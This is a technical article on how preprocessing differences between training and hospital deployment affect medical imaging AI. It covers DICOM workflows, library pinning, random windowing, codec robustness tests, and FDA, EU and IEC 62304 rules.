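Bridge, Gorman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Highdicom* that developers should train on the same kind of file that the hospital will send. Converting the files to a research format first discards header information that can't be recovered from the converted files. A model meant for clinical use needs a pipeline that works from the raw files anyway, so they recommend using the raw files from the start of training.

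To show that keeping files in DICOM is practical, the team behind the highdicom library trained a lung nodule detector on CT scans and a lung cancer classifier on microscope slides, with every stored file in DICOM. They then connected one model of each kind to an image archive like those in hospitals. The software fetched scans over the network, ran the models and stored the results back in the archive. The team did not test whether this made the models more accurate than training on converted files. Highdicom deals mainly with annotations and model outputs, so developers still have to write the windowing and resizing code.

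The main practical objection is speed. Heavy preprocessing in Pang and colleagues' brain MRI experiment took 89 seconds per scan, so 20,000 scans would take about 490 hours if processed one at a time. Developers therefore run the slow steps once and save the results. Bridge and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow assumes no intermediate files, although they suggest DICOM could store some of them. Saved files cause no mismatch if the hospital runs the same code that made them, but a second version of that code written for the hospital can cause one.

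Many developers also lack raw files, because the publishers of collections such as ChestX-ray14 and BraTS processed the images before release. Even Bridge and colleagues had to convert their microscope slides to DICOM before training.

### What pinning costs

Pinned libraries miss security fixes, which matters for image decoders because a malicious file can exploit a bug in them. In September 2023, for example, Pillow 10.0.1 fixed a vulnerability in its bundled WebP decoder. Updating a library may, however, change the pixel arrays passed to the model. The vendor can limit this risk by updating only the affected library and rerunning the reference cases before release, but it has to keep doing this for as long as the product is in use.

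New hardware can also force an update. A container includes the libraries but not the graphics processor or its driver, and an old build of PyTorch may not run on a new generation of graphics processors. A hospital that replaces its server may therefore need a newer version of PyTorch, which may have different resizing defaults.

A container also can't correct changes made before the file reaches it. In the Toronto kidney trial, applying the original preprocessing steps to the PNG files did not solve the problem, so a container with only those steps would have failed too. The same limitation applies if a PACS sends compressed copies or an upgrade changes the sharpness of mammograms.

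### Training with varied windows

Østmo and colleagues trained networks to outline liver tumours on CT using a method they call random windowing. For each training scan, the software varies the window's centre and width at random around a base setting, applies the window to the raw Hounsfield units and scales the result to between 0 and 1. After training, the networks always receive scans windowed at the base setting.

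Several widely used systems, including nnU-Net, vary brightness and contrast only after clipping, when the values outside the window are already lost. A brightness change can then turn black air or white bone an unrealistic grey. Random windowing starts from the raw scan, so it can include values that the usual window would have clipped.

The networks trained on one public collection, LiTS, and the researchers tested them on three others. The table gives mean Dice scores for tumours:

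| Variation in training | HepaticVessel, 303 scans | CRLM, 197 scans | HCC-TACE, 104 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intensity changes | 0.507 | 0.600 | 0.305 |
| nnU-Net's standard changes | 0.544 | 0.606 | 0.373 |
| Random windowing | 0.566 | 0.617 | 0.393 |

Training for this tolerance barely changed the Dice score on LiTS itself. A three-dimensional network scored 0.692 without intensity changes, 0.701 with random widths and 0.690 with random centres. In a separate comparison on HepaticVessel, random windowing raised the share of tumours found from 0.735 to 0.785 but lowered the share of reported tumours that were real from 0.624 to 0.597.

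These results show tolerance to differences between scans, such as the timing of the contrast dye. Østmo and colleagues used the base window in every test, so they did not measure what would happen if a hospital used a different one. A network trained this way would probably cope better with a moderate change in the window.

Random windowing also weakens the link between an input value and its Hounsfield units. This works for tumours, which differ from the tissue around them, but some diagnoses depend on the absolute value. Fatty liver, for example, can lower the whole liver from about 60 HU to below 40 HU on CT without contrast dye. A random shift of 60 HU during training would hide that change unless the network learned to compare the liver with another organ. Østmo and colleagues report weaker results on scans without contrast dye and suggest a variant that preserves the Hounsfield units.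 On HepaticVessel, the variant scored 0.527 and the full method 0.565.

### Testing on an unseen codec

A better test of tolerance leaves one type of processing out of training. *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation* (Siyavashi, Shirzad and Herglotz, 2026) does this with three video compression methods, or codecs. The paper concerns remote surgery and ultrasound, where limited bandwidth makes lossy compression hard to avoid.

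They trained nnU-Net to outline the prostate on 1,462 uncompressed ultrasound volumes. They then continued training on volumes compressed with two of the codecs at six strengths, leaving a fifth of the samples uncompressed, and tested the network on 299 other volumes compressed with the third codec. The table gives the average Dice score over the six strengths:

| Codec left out of training | Original network | Network trained on the other two codecs |
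|---|---|---|
| H.264 | 0.790 | 0.823 |
| HEVC | 0.805 | 0.817 |
| AV1 | 0.853 | 0.816 |

The gain was largest at the strongest H.264 setting, where the score rose from 0.626 to about 0.78 even though the network had never trained on H.264. With AV1, the extra training lowered the average score, probably because AV1 compressed the images less at the settings used. Its smallest files were about seven times as large as those of the other two codecs, so the original network had little trouble with them and the extra training had little to improve.

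Siyavashi and colleagues also trained a network on all three codecs. It scored about 0.83 at nearly every compression strength, while the original scored 0.857 to 0.865 on lightly compressed images. They call this drop small, but even on lightly compressed images the new network falls slightly below 0.84, the lowest mean score they set as acceptable.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how heavily the images will be compressed. The uncompressed volumes use 8 bits per voxel, so the strongest H.264 setting, at 0.007 bits per voxel, compresses them by more than 1,000:1. The original network stayed above 0.84 at 0.071 bits per voxel, or about 110:1. A hospital that compresses images at 10:1 would be better off keeping the original network and setting a fixed limit on compression.

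Few other medical studies test whether a model tolerates a pipeline left out of its training. Outside medicine, *SysNoise* also tested random resizing only on methods used in training.

### Models that need less preprocessing

Developers can also avoid a mismatch by removing the step that causes it. Pacheco and colleagues' three-dimensional tumour network did almost as well without skull stripping, and a hospital that installed that version would have no stripping tool to match.

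For foundation models, Luu and colleagues recommend strict consistency in skull stripping, including the same tools, thresholds and quality checks. They also see value in training on each scan with and without the skull, so the network learns to handle either version. A developer can do both by using one fixed tool for the stripped copies and keeping the unstripped ones.

Older iterative methods for aligning brain scans calculate each alignment from the two scans themselves, so they have no training pipeline to match. According to *The LUMirage*, they are not sensitive to preprocessing in the same way as VFA, the network that aligns brain scans. Changing the orientation of the images made no significant difference to VFA's results, although cropping did.

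A network's design can also make it more tolerant of variation. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) describes a model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease that divides a brain scan into blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels. A block near a boundary can belong partly to two brain regions, so a small alignment error changes the proportions instead of reassigning the whole block. The model had an AUC of 0.912. An artificial bias field lowered it by at most 0.009, while halving the contrast lowered it by 0.034. Doubling the contrast raised it by 0.015, so the original setting was apparently not the best for this model.

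### Faults that a model should not tolerate

Training a network to tolerate variation can help only if the image array still contains the information the network needs. If a missing intercept has turned soft tissue and bone uniformly white, no network can tell them apart. Random windowing worked best with changes of about 60 to 80 HU, much smaller than the 1,024 HU shift that a missing intercept causes in every value.

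Correcting an inverted X-ray using the image header is simpler and more reliable than training a network on both versions, though a developer could do the latter because inversion loses no information. If the header field is missing, the software can stop with an error.

Training a model to tolerate variation can hide faults in the pipeline. A network trained on randomly flipped and rescaled images might give scores in the usual range for a reversed X-ray or a scan with the wrong voxel spacing, so monitoring the scores would not reveal that the reported side or size was wrong.

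For faults like these, the pipeline should reject the scan rather than guess. Innolitics' sample code assumes a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 when the fields are missing. It could instead stop unless the developer has confirmed that the files already hold Hounsfield units. Rejections take up staff time, but they give the hospital something specific to ask the vendor about.

### Who has to act when preprocessing changes

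A manufacturer that changes the preprocessing in its own product has to assess the change. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission to the FDA. The manufacturer can instead have the FDA review a predetermined change control plan in advance, then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan may still need one.

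A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. For example, it could allow a new resizing library if no score on the reference cases changes by more than 0.01. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) gives the FDA's current recommendations, which are not legally binding. It replaced a version from December 2024.

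The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft from January 2025. Finalizing it is a top agency priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Regulators in other countries are also adopting change control plans. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports on new guidance from an international regulators' forum that aims to harmonize the rules for software.

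The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to specify the minimum hardware, network and security conditions their software needs. Anyone else who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations, so a hospital that rewrites a vendor's preprocessing code could become legally responsible for the result. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, and requires such AI to be suitably accurate and robust.

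These rules work less well when the change is outside the product, such as a new compression setting in the PACS, because the vendor may never hear about it. The vendor can reduce this risk by listing the accepted file types and compression limits in the instructions and making the product reject anything else. The hospital then has to check those limits whenever it changes the PACS.

### Third-party libraries and IEC 62304

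Much preprocessing code comes from third-party libraries. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, classifies many such components as "software of unknown provenance". It requires manufacturers to record the name, maker and version of each one. If the software's failure could injure someone, manufacturers must also specify what the component has to do and review its published list of known bugs.

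Developers who record software versions can trace a mismatch to an update, but the cause may not be on a list of known bugs. The changes to antialiasing defaults in scikit-image and TorchVision, for example, were deliberate, so they appeared in release notes instead. A manufacturer also has to read those notes and compare the arrays that the old and new versions produce.

The standard is older than most of the AI products that rely on it. DIN's *Medical device software* (2026) lists a German edition still based on the 2006 text and a 2015 amendment. The Johner Institute, which advises device manufacturers, expects no final draft of the second edition before 2028, so that edition may not be published until 2029. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists a separate standard on testing AI devices, IEC 63450, as open for public comment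 in Germany from July to September 2026.

### What published papers need to disclose

Hospitals and researchers who rebuild a pipeline from a paper depend on what its authors disclose. CLAIM, a 2020 reporting checklist for medical imaging AI that was updated in 2024, asks authors to describe preprocessing in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The 2020 version mentions normalization, resizing, bit depth and window settings, along with software versions and configuration.

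Even a paper that covers all these points can omit a decision that changes the array. Luu and Tuchinov disclose in a footnote that five scans in a public brain MRI collection have two conflicting voxel sizes in their files, 0.9375 mm and 1.0 mm, and that they used the first. If all three dimensions differ this way, the choice changes the calculated volume of a tumour by about 21%. Few authors would think to mention such a detail, and readers could not guess it from a list of preprocessing steps. If developers published a few reference scans, including the unusual ones, with their final arrays, anyone who rebuilds the pipeline could check for such differences.
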